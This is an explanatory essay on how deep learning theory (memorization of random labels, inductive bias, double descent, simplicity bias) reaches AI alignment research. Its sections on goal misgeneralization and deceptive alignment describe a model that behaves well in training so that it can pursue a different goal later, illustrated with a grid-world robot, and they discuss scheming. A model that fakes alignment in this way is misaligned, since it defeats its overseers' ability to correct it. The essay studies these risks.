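# How Results from Mainstream Deep Learning Theory Reach AI Alignment Research

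## What the two fields study and what counts as using a result

Deep learning theory is the study of why and how neural networks learn, including how training proceeds and why a trained network gives good answers on examples it was not trained on. AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems whose aims and behaviour match what their designers intend, including in situations the designers did not foresee. The two fields are connected because most of the systems that worry alignment researchers are neural networks, whose behaviour results from the training process that theorists are trying to describe.

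A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It might take an image as input and output a guess about what the image shows, and changing the parameters changes the guess. Training usually means some version of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The parameters start at random values. The algorithm takes a small batch of training examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are), works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Large models go through millions of these steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the training can record every parameter and every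 gradient. However, the parts of the system interact in ways too complicated to follow.

A network *generalizes* when it does well on both its training examples and new ones. The *generalization gap* is the difference between the probability that a model gets a new example wrong and the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. According to classical theory, limiting how many different functions a learner can express keeps this gap small, because a learner flexible enough to fit anything will also fit noise. Modern networks are *overparameterized*, which means they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly, so by this reasoning they should generalize badly.

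### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. One frog might be labeled a truck and another a ship, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data without changing the training settings.

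The networks fitted it anyway. The table gives the results with the usual aids to generalization switched off.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

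Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on scrambled labels had only memorized their training set. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Convolutional networks could also fit labels attached to images of random pixels.

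*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical account can't be defended by saying that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what a network could express. If the reachable set of functions were small, it would contain nothing that matches an arbitrary labelling, and training error on the random labels would have stayed high. Instead, it fell to zero or close to it. Some of the standard measures of flexibility in effect measure how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For these networks they are near their maximum, so the bounds based on them give no useful guarantee.

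Explicit regularization (penalties and other techniques that discourage overfitting) doesn't explain why these networks generalize either. Switching all of it off on ImageNet cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Later work added another puzzle, double descent, in which test error falls again as a network grows past the size at which it first fits its training data.

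### Inductive bias

Many functions fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them generalize, so something must steer training toward those that do. This is the *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner arrive at one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In the table above, Inception and the plain three-layer network have similar parameter counts and both fit the true training labels perfectly, yet Inception gets 86% of test images right and the three-layer network gets 52%. The difference must come from the inductive biases of the two architectures.

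Zhang and colleagues also analyzed a linear model with more weights than training examples, so that the equations Xw = y (inputs times weights equals labels) have infinitely many solutions. If SGD starts from w = 0, every update adds a multiple of some training input to w, so the final w is a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such w solves the equations, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. SGD reaches this solution without any penalty on large weights, because of how it updates w and where it starts. Theorists call this *implicit regularization*. It doesn't explain very much by itself. On a set of handwritten digits, better image preprocessing halved the test error while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

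One can describe an inductive bias from the side of the optimizer, as here, or as a prior, a weighting over functions that exists before any data come in. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives both descriptions. The second suits Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, who thinks the field has overdramatized the whole affair. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model that works directly with a prior over functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably. An old theorem covers such cases. Give each function h in a countable list a prior weight P(h). Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

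true error ≤ training error + Δ·√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and Δ the range of the error measure. The size of the list doesn't appear. A network may be able to express any amount of nonsense, provided the function it ends up with had a high weight to begin with. Wilson gives high weight to functions that compress to a small file, and gets useful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

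Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple" in such explanations. How short a description is depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. The theorem above isn't quite a counterexample because, as Wilson himself says, it holds for any prior, so a prior that favoured convoluted functions would come with an equally valid guarantee. The guarantee is stronger when the prior matches the function that fits the data. Much alignment reasoning relies on the fact that simplicity produces this match, which is an empirical claim about networks and the data people train them on.

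### The question alignment researchers bring

Nearly all of this theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, but alignment researchers worry about what happens when they don't. According to *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), training data fix a model's behaviour on only a narrow slice of inputs. Infinitely many functions agree on that slice and differ elsewhere, so inductive bias decides what the model does in deployment. A bound on the generalization gap doesn't cover those other inputs, but the idea of inductive bias still applies to them, which is a large part of its appeal.

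The standard illustration uses the video game CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well game-playing agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels, rewarding it only for collecting the coin, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, and the learner's inductive bias led it to learn to go right.

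In a follow-up test, Langosco and colleagues found that two networks in the same agent, trained in the same run, had learned different wrong targets. The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the actor reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, away from the spot the critic rated highest.

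Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But this fix requires knowing which two goals the training data fail to distinguish and being able to build a level that separates them.

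### Deceptive alignment

No such level is easy to build for the case that alignment researchers fear most, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They apply it to mesa-optimizers, their term for trained models that themselves search for actions that further some objective. They give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update; the model must represent that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea which one; and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

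Their toy example is a robot on a 3 × 3 grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B in the other three, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows these rules and has B as its objective will therefore go to A during training, just as a robot with A as its objective would.

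This is why good training behaviour can't rule deception out. The loss depends on the model's outputs, and both robots give the same outputs on the training inputs. Further tests of the same kind add little if the model can recognize a test. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, prefers the word "scheming" and reserves it for models that play along in order to gain power. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to play along, which could lower its performance, so the two kinds of model may not perform equally well in practice. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that standard methods, applied to a goal-directed and situationally aware model of somewhat more than human ability, would produce a schemer. This estimate is subjective and not based on an experiment. The CoinRun agent deceived nobody, since nothing suggests it had any notion of being in training.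 It resembles the deceptive case only in that different goals can earn identical scores. Predicting which goal training will produce therefore requires studying inductive bias or looking inside the network.

### Cited, argued from, built on

So alignment researchers have a reason to read deep learning theory. How much they use it is a separate question, and "use" can mean quite different things.

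Some results are only *cited*. Langosco and colleagues remark that a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it relies on features the network's inductive bias favours, citing theoretical work on simplicity by Valle-Pérez and others. None of the paper's experiments depend on that work.

A result is *argued from* when it serves as a premise. Hubinger and colleagues cite a finding that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without regularization. They reason that a search procedure encodes complicated behaviour compactly, and conclude that the more training favours simple solutions, the more it favours mesa-optimizers. If the finding is wrong, or concerns a different sort of simplicity, it no longer supports that conclusion.

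Alignment work *builds on* a result when it incorporates the result's mathematics or method. Langosco and colleagues built on CoinRun, a benchmark that others had designed to measure generalization, by moving the coin. Building on theorems is rarer than building on benchmarks. AISI has suggested that researchers use quantities from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of degenerate models, to predict changes in a model's honesty. The suggestion doesn't count as building on the theory until someone carries it out.

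A paper can rely on some results more than others, as Langosco and colleagues' paper does, so counting references alone will overstate the influence of theory.

### Following a result across

Reference lists are still the first place to look, but they miss a good deal because alignment researchers do much of their thinking on public forums. For example, a citation index would record very little of the exchange around *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post from an alignment training programme. The post begins with the question of what notion of simplicity would predict the agent's choice in CoinRun, and turns to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks, for an answer. It names the theory papers it draws on. Four later posts link back to it, three from the same month and one from October 2025. In the comments, one reader supplies further papers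 and says that alignment research should be more aware of such results, while another points out that the kernel leaves out significant aspects of real training.

Results can also move between the fields through people. Co-authorship can show that a theorist and an alignment researcher worked on the same problem, and a researcher who changes jobs can bring a whole set of methods to a new group. To show that a particular theorem carried over, both are weaker evidence than a reference. Someone who changes jobs, for example, may bring ways of thinking without using the theorems in the new work.

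"Mainstream theory" here means research done and funded without a safety motive. The label describes how researchers framed and funded their work, not what they believe. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Berkeley and Google's laboratories, presented their question as a route to more interpretable networks and more reliable design. They didn't mention the dangers of advanced AI, and their views on those dangers can't be determined from the paper. Simon and colleagues, theorists mostly at American universities, list safety as one of three reasons to want a theory of deep learning, alongside scientific curiosity and practical engineering. They hope such a theory will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, which makes their paper a borderline case. Funding can be just as mixed. The AI Safety Camp and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for the work of Langosco and colleagues,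 but one member of the team also had support from Germany's national research foundation.

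## Double descent and the claim that larger models are simpler

In double descent, a model's test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly), and then falls again. In December 2019 an alignment researcher used this pattern to argue that larger models are in one sense simpler than smaller ones, and that this makes some dangerous kinds of model more likely. To judge the argument, we need to know why the error falls the second time, and we can calculate the answer for linear regression.

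### The curve in linear regression

Suppose each example has p features, all of them independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance s. Someone fits the weights to n examples by least squares. If many weight vectors fit exactly, they take the one with the smallest norm, which is also where SGD ends up when it starts from zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected squared error on a new example for every n and p. If the model includes every feature that affects the label, the error is

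s + s·p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2,

s + s·n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) when p ≥ n + 2,

and infinite in between. The first s is the noise in the new label, which no model can predict. The next term is the variance, the error that comes from noise in the training labels leaking into the fitted weights. The last term is the bias, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The table works this out for n = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and s = 0.04.

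| Parameters p | Variance term | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02s = 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 98 | 98s = 3.92 | 0 | 3.92 |
| 102 | 100s = 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 200 | 1.01s = 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1000 | 0.11s = 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The variance becomes very large near p = n because exactly one weight vector then fits all the labels, including their noise. Some combination of features will barely vary across the training examples, and fitting the noise along that combination takes very large weights. With more features, other weight vectors also fit the labels, and the minimum-norm solution fits the noise with small weights spread over many features. Above the threshold, the variance is s times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, where X is the n × p matrix of training inputs. Each of the n diagonal entries of this inverse is the reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with p − n + 1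 degrees of freedom, which has mean 1/(p − n − 1), so the expected trace is n/(p − n − 1).

The bias arises because the training inputs span only an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space, and the minimum-norm solution has no component outside it. If the subspace is randomly oriented, it captures n/p of ‖β‖² on average, and the solution misses the rest.

In the table, the bias undoes much of the second descent. The model with 1000 parameters does worse than the one with 200, and the one with 50 does better than both, because the extra features carry no information about the label. Larger models do better only when the added features carry some signal. The paper's main example has 40 training examples and 100 features that all matter a little, and the model gets a random subset of the features. With the paper's settings (s = 0.04 again), the formula gives an error of 1.04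 for a model with no features, about 26 with 38 features, and 0.67 with all 100. But if someone knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the best model is small. With squared weights falling off as 1/j², the top 14 features give an error of about 0.12.

The second descent depends on the features as well as the number of parameters. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar and colleagues (2019) give one set of features for which the minimum-norm solution generalizes well and another for which it generalizes extremely poorly. Gaussian features are also a convenient assumption. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls the Gaussian result well known but says such features often have little practical use.

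### From random features to neural networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) coined the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their cleanest experiments used a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, so fitting it amounts to minimum-norm regression. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier, and then fell below the error of the best small model. The norm of the weights rose and fell with the test error. They found the same pattern in small fully trained networks, random forests and boosted decision trees.

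Their explanation was that larger models contain smoother functions that fit the data. In an illustration with ten data points on a line, a fit with 4,000 random features was visibly smoother than one with 40 and had a smaller norm, about 159 compared with about 695.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in architectures that practitioners were using. The team included Boaz Barak, a theorist who later moved into alignment work, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They trained ResNets (a standard image architecture) and plainer convolutional networks on CIFAR images, and Transformers on translation, varying the width and training for as many as 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked when the network was just wide enough to fit its training set. The test error of a single large network could also fall, rise and fall again during training.

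More data could also hurt performance. Some Transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues explain all of this with one quantity, the *effective model complexity*, which is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. They conjecture that the peak occurs when this quantity is close to the number of training examples. Wider networks and longer training raise the effective model complexity, whereas adding data raises the number of training examples towards it. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be, and they used 0.1.

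Random errors in the training labels made the peaks much larger. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels showed only a plateau near the threshold, which became a peak once some of the labels were random. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on translation, test error peaked as model size grew even without added noise. Double descent over training time seems more fragile, since every case in Nakkiran and colleagues' summary of their experiments has at least 10% label noise. They think this noise stands in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can represent, so that hard problems with clean labels would behave the same way.

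### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, posted *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) on the day the results of the *Deep Double Descent* paper appeared on OpenAI's blog, or shortly after. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, then asked why he thought the effect was so important, and Hubinger answered with a second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019).

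1. At the interpolation threshold very few functions fit the training data, perhaps only one realistic one. Past the threshold many do.
2. Test error falls past the threshold because SGD can then settle on whichever of these functions its inductive bias favours.
3. That bias is roughly a bias toward simplicity. So among models with zero training error, the larger ones are simpler.
4. Inductive biases therefore go on mattering as models grow.
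5. An optimizer is a simple, compressed way to produce complicated behaviour, so a simplicity bias favours mesa-optimizers. It also favours simple proxies for the intended goal, and it might favour deceptive alignment.

Hubinger argued that past the interpolation threshold the training error is already zero, so any further improvement must come from the implicit prior. He was responding to a claim he had heard several times, that inductive biases will lose their influence as datasets and models grow, just as a Bayesian's prior does given enough evidence.

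The regression example supports the first two steps fairly well, since it has one exact solution at p = n and infinitely many to choose from when p > n. Nakkiran and colleagues offer the same account for deep networks as an intuition, but say the actual mechanism is an open question.

However, the claim that all of the improvement comes from the prior is too strong. A larger model can also represent functions that the smaller one couldn't, which is why adding useful features lowered the error in the regression example and adding useless ones didn't. Shah made much the same point in the comments, writing that if a Bayesian learner shows double descent, it is because the best hypothesis wasn't among those it had been considering before. Hubinger replied that this was exactly his model. If so, the second descent combines two effects, a better set of candidates and a bias toward good ones within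 that set, and we can't distinguish these effects by looking at the test-error curve.

The bias also doesn't have to come from SGD. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as SGD, and others in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low loss, which still generalized competitively. He takes this to mean that the parameter settings that fit and generalize well vastly outnumber those that fit but generalize badly. This is compatible with Hubinger's argument, since a footnote to his second post counts the architecture as part of the implicit prior.

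### Whether the effect reaches realistic training

The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only if one trains far longer than necessary. In practice people use *early stopping*, halting training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and performance then improves steadily with model size. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the bump in error. He thought the more interesting lesson was that bigger models are better partly because they have better inductive biases, not just because they fit larger datasets. Samsamoa accepted that both factors were at work but saw no sharp switch from one to the other.

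The experimental evidence mostly supports samsamoa. Nakkiran and colleagues write that many of their effects often disappear with optimal early stopping, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the company's summary of the paper, limits the claim to models trained without early stopping or regularization. In at least one exception, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels kept their peak even with optimal early stopping. Explicit regularization can have the same effect as early stopping. Belkin, Hsu and Xu note that in the linear case, a correctly tuned penalty on large weights removes the double-descent shape entirely.

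More generally, Shah accepted that double descent "is a real effect that occurs in some situations" but doubted that it happens in the vast majority of realistic ones. "Larger models are simpler" sounded so strange to him that he preferred to start from the premise that larger models are more complex and infer that something odd must be going on with double descent. The results on CIFAR-10 with clean labels support his caution about how common the effect is.

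He also expected powerful AI systems to be underparameterized, with far too few parameters to fit all their data, so a claim about models with zero training error wouldn't apply to them. Belkin and colleagues had already estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take around a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. They considered the classical U-shaped curve the better guide in such cases. The objection has held up well, and Wilson remarks that large language models are in many cases not overparameterized.

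Hubinger had partly addressed this. He wrote that inductive biases also matter before the threshold if training is short, because the data haven't yet overridden them. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that double descent doesn't support. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, asked whether a person's mental model of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's. In response, Hubinger narrowed the post's last sentence, which had given greater simplicity as the reason larger models generalize better and now gives it as one reason alongside a better fit. He added in the comments that what double descent definitely shows applies to models with zero training error on a fixed dataset, and that a brain has presumably had far more data than any classifier.

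The fourth step of the argument is probably true anyway, as the CoinRun agent suggests, and it doesn't depend on an interpolation threshold. Shah thought the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't rest on double descent either. He pointed out that humans are also "underparameterized" and should still count as mesa-optimizers.

### Smaller norm and simpler algorithm

The most serious difficulty is the word "simpler". Belkin and colleagues wrote that larger classes of functions let them find solutions that "have smaller norm and are thus 'simpler'". When Hubinger quoted this passage in his first post, he left out the norm and kept only "simpler". He also cut the sentence that identifies the inductive bias with smoothness, as measured by a particular norm. There is no reason to think he meant to mislead anyone, and the original does call its rule a form of Occam's razor. But the shortened version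 reads as a claim about simplicity in general, while the conclusion about optimizers needs a specific kind of simplicity.

That kind of simplicity is *description length*, the length of the shortest program or code that specifies a function. In linear regression, a solution can have a small norm and still have a long description. Suppose the true rule is "copy feature 7", with no noise and 100 training examples. The true rule has a squared norm of 1, while the minimum-norm solution has an average squared norm of 0.5 with 200 features and 0.1 with 1000. Measured by norm, the largest model is the simplest. Yet it puts a weight of only about 0.1 on feature 7 and spreads the rest over the other 999 features. The true rule can be written in three words, but describing this solution takes a thousand different weights or the training data that produced them.

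John Maxwell raised this problem under Hubinger's second post, with examples of his own. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. He added that even if smooth functions do tend to be compressible, mesa-optimizers and the functions SGD finds might both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals.

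Hubinger recognized that the choice of measure matters. Because larger models' weights contain a lot of noise, he didn't think these models have lower Kolmogorov complexity (the formal version of description length). But he suspected they would be simpler if one could count only the "essential complexity".

Some evidence now supports this suspicion. According to Wilson, larger trained networks can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. He also cites work by Goldblum and colleagues in which larger language models generated text of lower Kolmogorov complexity. A related measure, *effective dimensionality*, is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Like test error, it rises up to the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it. Wilson writes that it is still an open question why larger models compress better. These results make the claim that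 larger models are simpler much more credible than it was in 2019. But they measure the compressibility of a whole network or its output, and a network can compress well without having any search procedure inside it.

Linear regression shows the full double-descent curve, even though a weighted sum of features cannot carry out a search procedure. The curve can at most show that training has some bias. To conclude that this bias favours mesa-optimizers, one also has to show that optimizers are simple by the measure that training actually favours.

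A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* gives a reason for doubt. Optimization algorithms are short because they repeat the same few lines in a loop. In a plain feedforward network, each weight acts once per input, so every turn of the loop needs its own set of weights, and training would have to find each set separately. The commenter acknowledged that recurrent networks are an exception because they reuse their weights in sequence. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back also has a kind of loop, so the objection is weaker for such models than for the image networks in the double-descent papers.

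The step to deceptive alignment is the most tentative. Hubinger based it on earlier arguments that the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, and the smallest circuits that perform a task could be "malign", meaning that they might contain optimizers with their own goals. Those arguments concern idealized searches over programs and circuits, and nothing in the double-descent experiments connects them to what SGD finds. Hubinger claimed only that strong simplicity and speed biases "could" create an incentive for deceptive alignment.

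### Memorized examples in superposition

Researchers at Anthropic used double descent differently, as something to look for inside a network. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Earlier toy models from the same group, trained on unlimited data, had shown *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Henighan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when data are scarce and the network can overfit, partly because a language model that recites a text from memory must be storing it somehow.

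Their inputs were lists of 10,000 numbers, each of which was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They rescaled every input to length one. The network compressed each input x into two hidden numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. They trained it on datasets of different sizes, with 50,000 updates each time.

When the dataset was small, the network stored training examples rather than features. The examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, while the directions assigned to the 10,000 features had no apparent order. When the dataset was large, the network gave five of the features directions that formed a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, where neither pattern was clear, the test loss rose to a peak before falling again. This was double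 descent in the amount of data, and it occurred without label noise. The unavoidable error from compressing 10,000 numbers into two seems to have acted as noise instead.

Two outside researchers checked the work. Adam Jermyn reproduced the pattern, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 for the original ones. In the intermediate range, his test losses reached 5,000, compared with roughly 1.01 in the original work. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also found that changing the penalty on large weights didn't move the transition point. Across very different levels of sparsity, the networks switched once the data contained each feature about ten times, though the match was less clean with more hidden dimensions. Marius Hobbhahn found the same behaviour with a tenth as many features and in several variants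 of the set-up. He extended the work in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, partly because he hoped that understanding memorization would help to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model).

Henighan and colleagues built on Nakkiran and colleagues' result by adopting its method. Much as the earlier team had, they varied model size and dataset size together and looked for a ridge of high error, which they then used to locate a change in how the network represents its data. They did not use any of the regression theorems. Personal contact may also have helped the method spread. Christopher Olah, a coauthor of the Anthropic study, had suggested in 2019 that Nakkiran's team plot model size against training time, which led them to look for double descent over the course of training. When the Anthropic study came out, it was still unknown whether anything like the polygons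 occurs in a real language model, and Henighan and colleagues called their account of overfitting naive.

Some influence also ran from alignment research back to mainstream theory. Rylan Schaeffer has said that the Anthropic study helped motivate *Double Descent Demystified*, a theoretical explainer. The paper traces the peak in ordinary linear regression to three conditions and shows on real datasets that removing any one of them makes the peak disappear.

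### Theorists in 2025 and 2026

Theorists still disagree about how much of double descent is left to explain. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and thinks existing theory covers it, since models far past the threshold fit the data equally well but are more compressible. Hubinger's first post had given its readers a rather different account. One called double descent perhaps the most striking fundamental discovery in machine learning in twenty years, and another wrote that it had noticeably changed their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive.

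Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, think the cause of double descent is still not well understood in full generality. In 2019, a commenter called FactorialCode asked Hubinger whether double descent still appears if one averages over the whole Bayesian posterior, so that every plausible setting of the parameters contributes to the prediction. Cheng and Spiegel's experiments happen to address this question, approximating such an average with eight long runs of a noisy version of SGD. With 20% label noise, ordinary networks showed the usual peak, but the average showed no pronounced peak.

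They then made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes equal probability, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.303. Near the threshold, the ordinary networks had a mean loss of 8.659, while the average stayed at 2.303. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one fitted function that makes confident, wrong predictions. Hubinger had sketched a Bayesian version of double descent in which the learner keeps only the most probable hypothesis. That learner also relies on one function, so the new result doesn't refute his sketch, but it suggests that the peak has more to do with using a single function than with Bayesian learning itself. The average is an approximation, and the theorem behind this interpretation assumes perfect samples from the posterior.

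The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the solved regression case as a result about one model and one estimator, and warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

It is harder to tell whether alignment researchers still argue from the effect. Hubinger's first post has three incoming links from 2025 and 2026, all in comments. The second has two, one from a September 2025 post about whether advanced language models might reason their way to different goals and one from a comment that December. A link can be a passing mention, so these counts show only that people still know the posts. Later arguments for scheming appeal to simplicity bias itself, which researchers have since tried to measure more directly than a test-error curve allows.

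## What experiments on simplicity bias have measured

One direct way to measure simplicity bias is to give an untrained network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough that the same function could appear more than once.

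The *parameter-function map* maps each setting of the parameters θ to the function f that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. The probability P(f) that random parameters produce f is the share of parameter space that produces f, often called the *volume* of f.

Valle Pérez and his coauthors studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output that was also 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network can express almost all of them. In up to 10^10 samples of the weights, some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be below one in 10^18. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r),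 or about 1% for the most common one. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the curve spans 39 orders of magnitude in probability, though 10^10 samples can directly reveal only about ten of those orders.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. Repetitive strings need only a small dictionary. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. They found a similar relationship in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, though there they approximated the probabilities and used a different measure of complexity.

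### The bound on probability

The theory behind the experiment comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, and applies to systems as different as RNA folding and financial models. For neural networks, it takes the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated description length of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

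Given the map from parameters to functions, one could in principle list every parameter setting, count how often each function occurs, and give the most frequent functions the shortest codes. A function with probability P would then need a code of only about log₂(1/P) bits. So if the map is easy to describe, a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space must have a short description.

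This argument applies to any sufficiently simple map, so it doesn't show that neural networks are biased. If each of the 2^128 functions had probability 2^−128, the bound would still hold, because no function needs much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and his coauthors acknowledge this and rely on the random draws to show the bias.

The bound also depends heavily on the constants a and b. With b = 0, a function with a description length of 100 bits has a probability of at most about 10^−30 if a = 1, but at most about 10^−15 if a = 0.5. True description length is uncomputable, so researchers use a compression algorithm's estimate instead. They usually fit a and b to the data or estimate them from basic facts about the map.

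### Whether training follows volume

These results describe networks with random weights, so they matter for trained networks only if training tends to find the functions with large volumes. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function. The first was the probability that SGD finds the function, starting from random weights and stopping once the network fits the training set. The second was the probability of getting the function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training set.

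In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images, so there were about 10^30 possible functions. They also needed to estimate how likely random weights that fit the training images are to produce each function. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network.

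The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process sample, and each function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The agreement also held, in some cases more loosely, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training and that the choice of optimizer has a second-order effect.

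The agreement is good evidence that volume matters, but it is less surprising than a match among 10^30 functions might seem. Both methods classified more than 98% of the 100 test images correctly on average, so a typical function made about two mistakes. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying its probabilities on individual images. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both methods tending to misclassify the same images. The experiment also treats two networks as identical if they agree on those 100 ordinary digits, even if they differ greatly on unusual inputs, which matter most for alignment.

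### How strong the bias has to be

Rescaling the random weights of a ReLU network barely changes its simplicity bias, so it is hard to show that this bias, rather than some other property, makes the network generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore used networks with tanh activations, whose simplicity bias weakens as the spread of the random weights grows. They again used functions of seven bits, training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and testing on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on the simpler targets, and all the networks did poorly on very complex ones.

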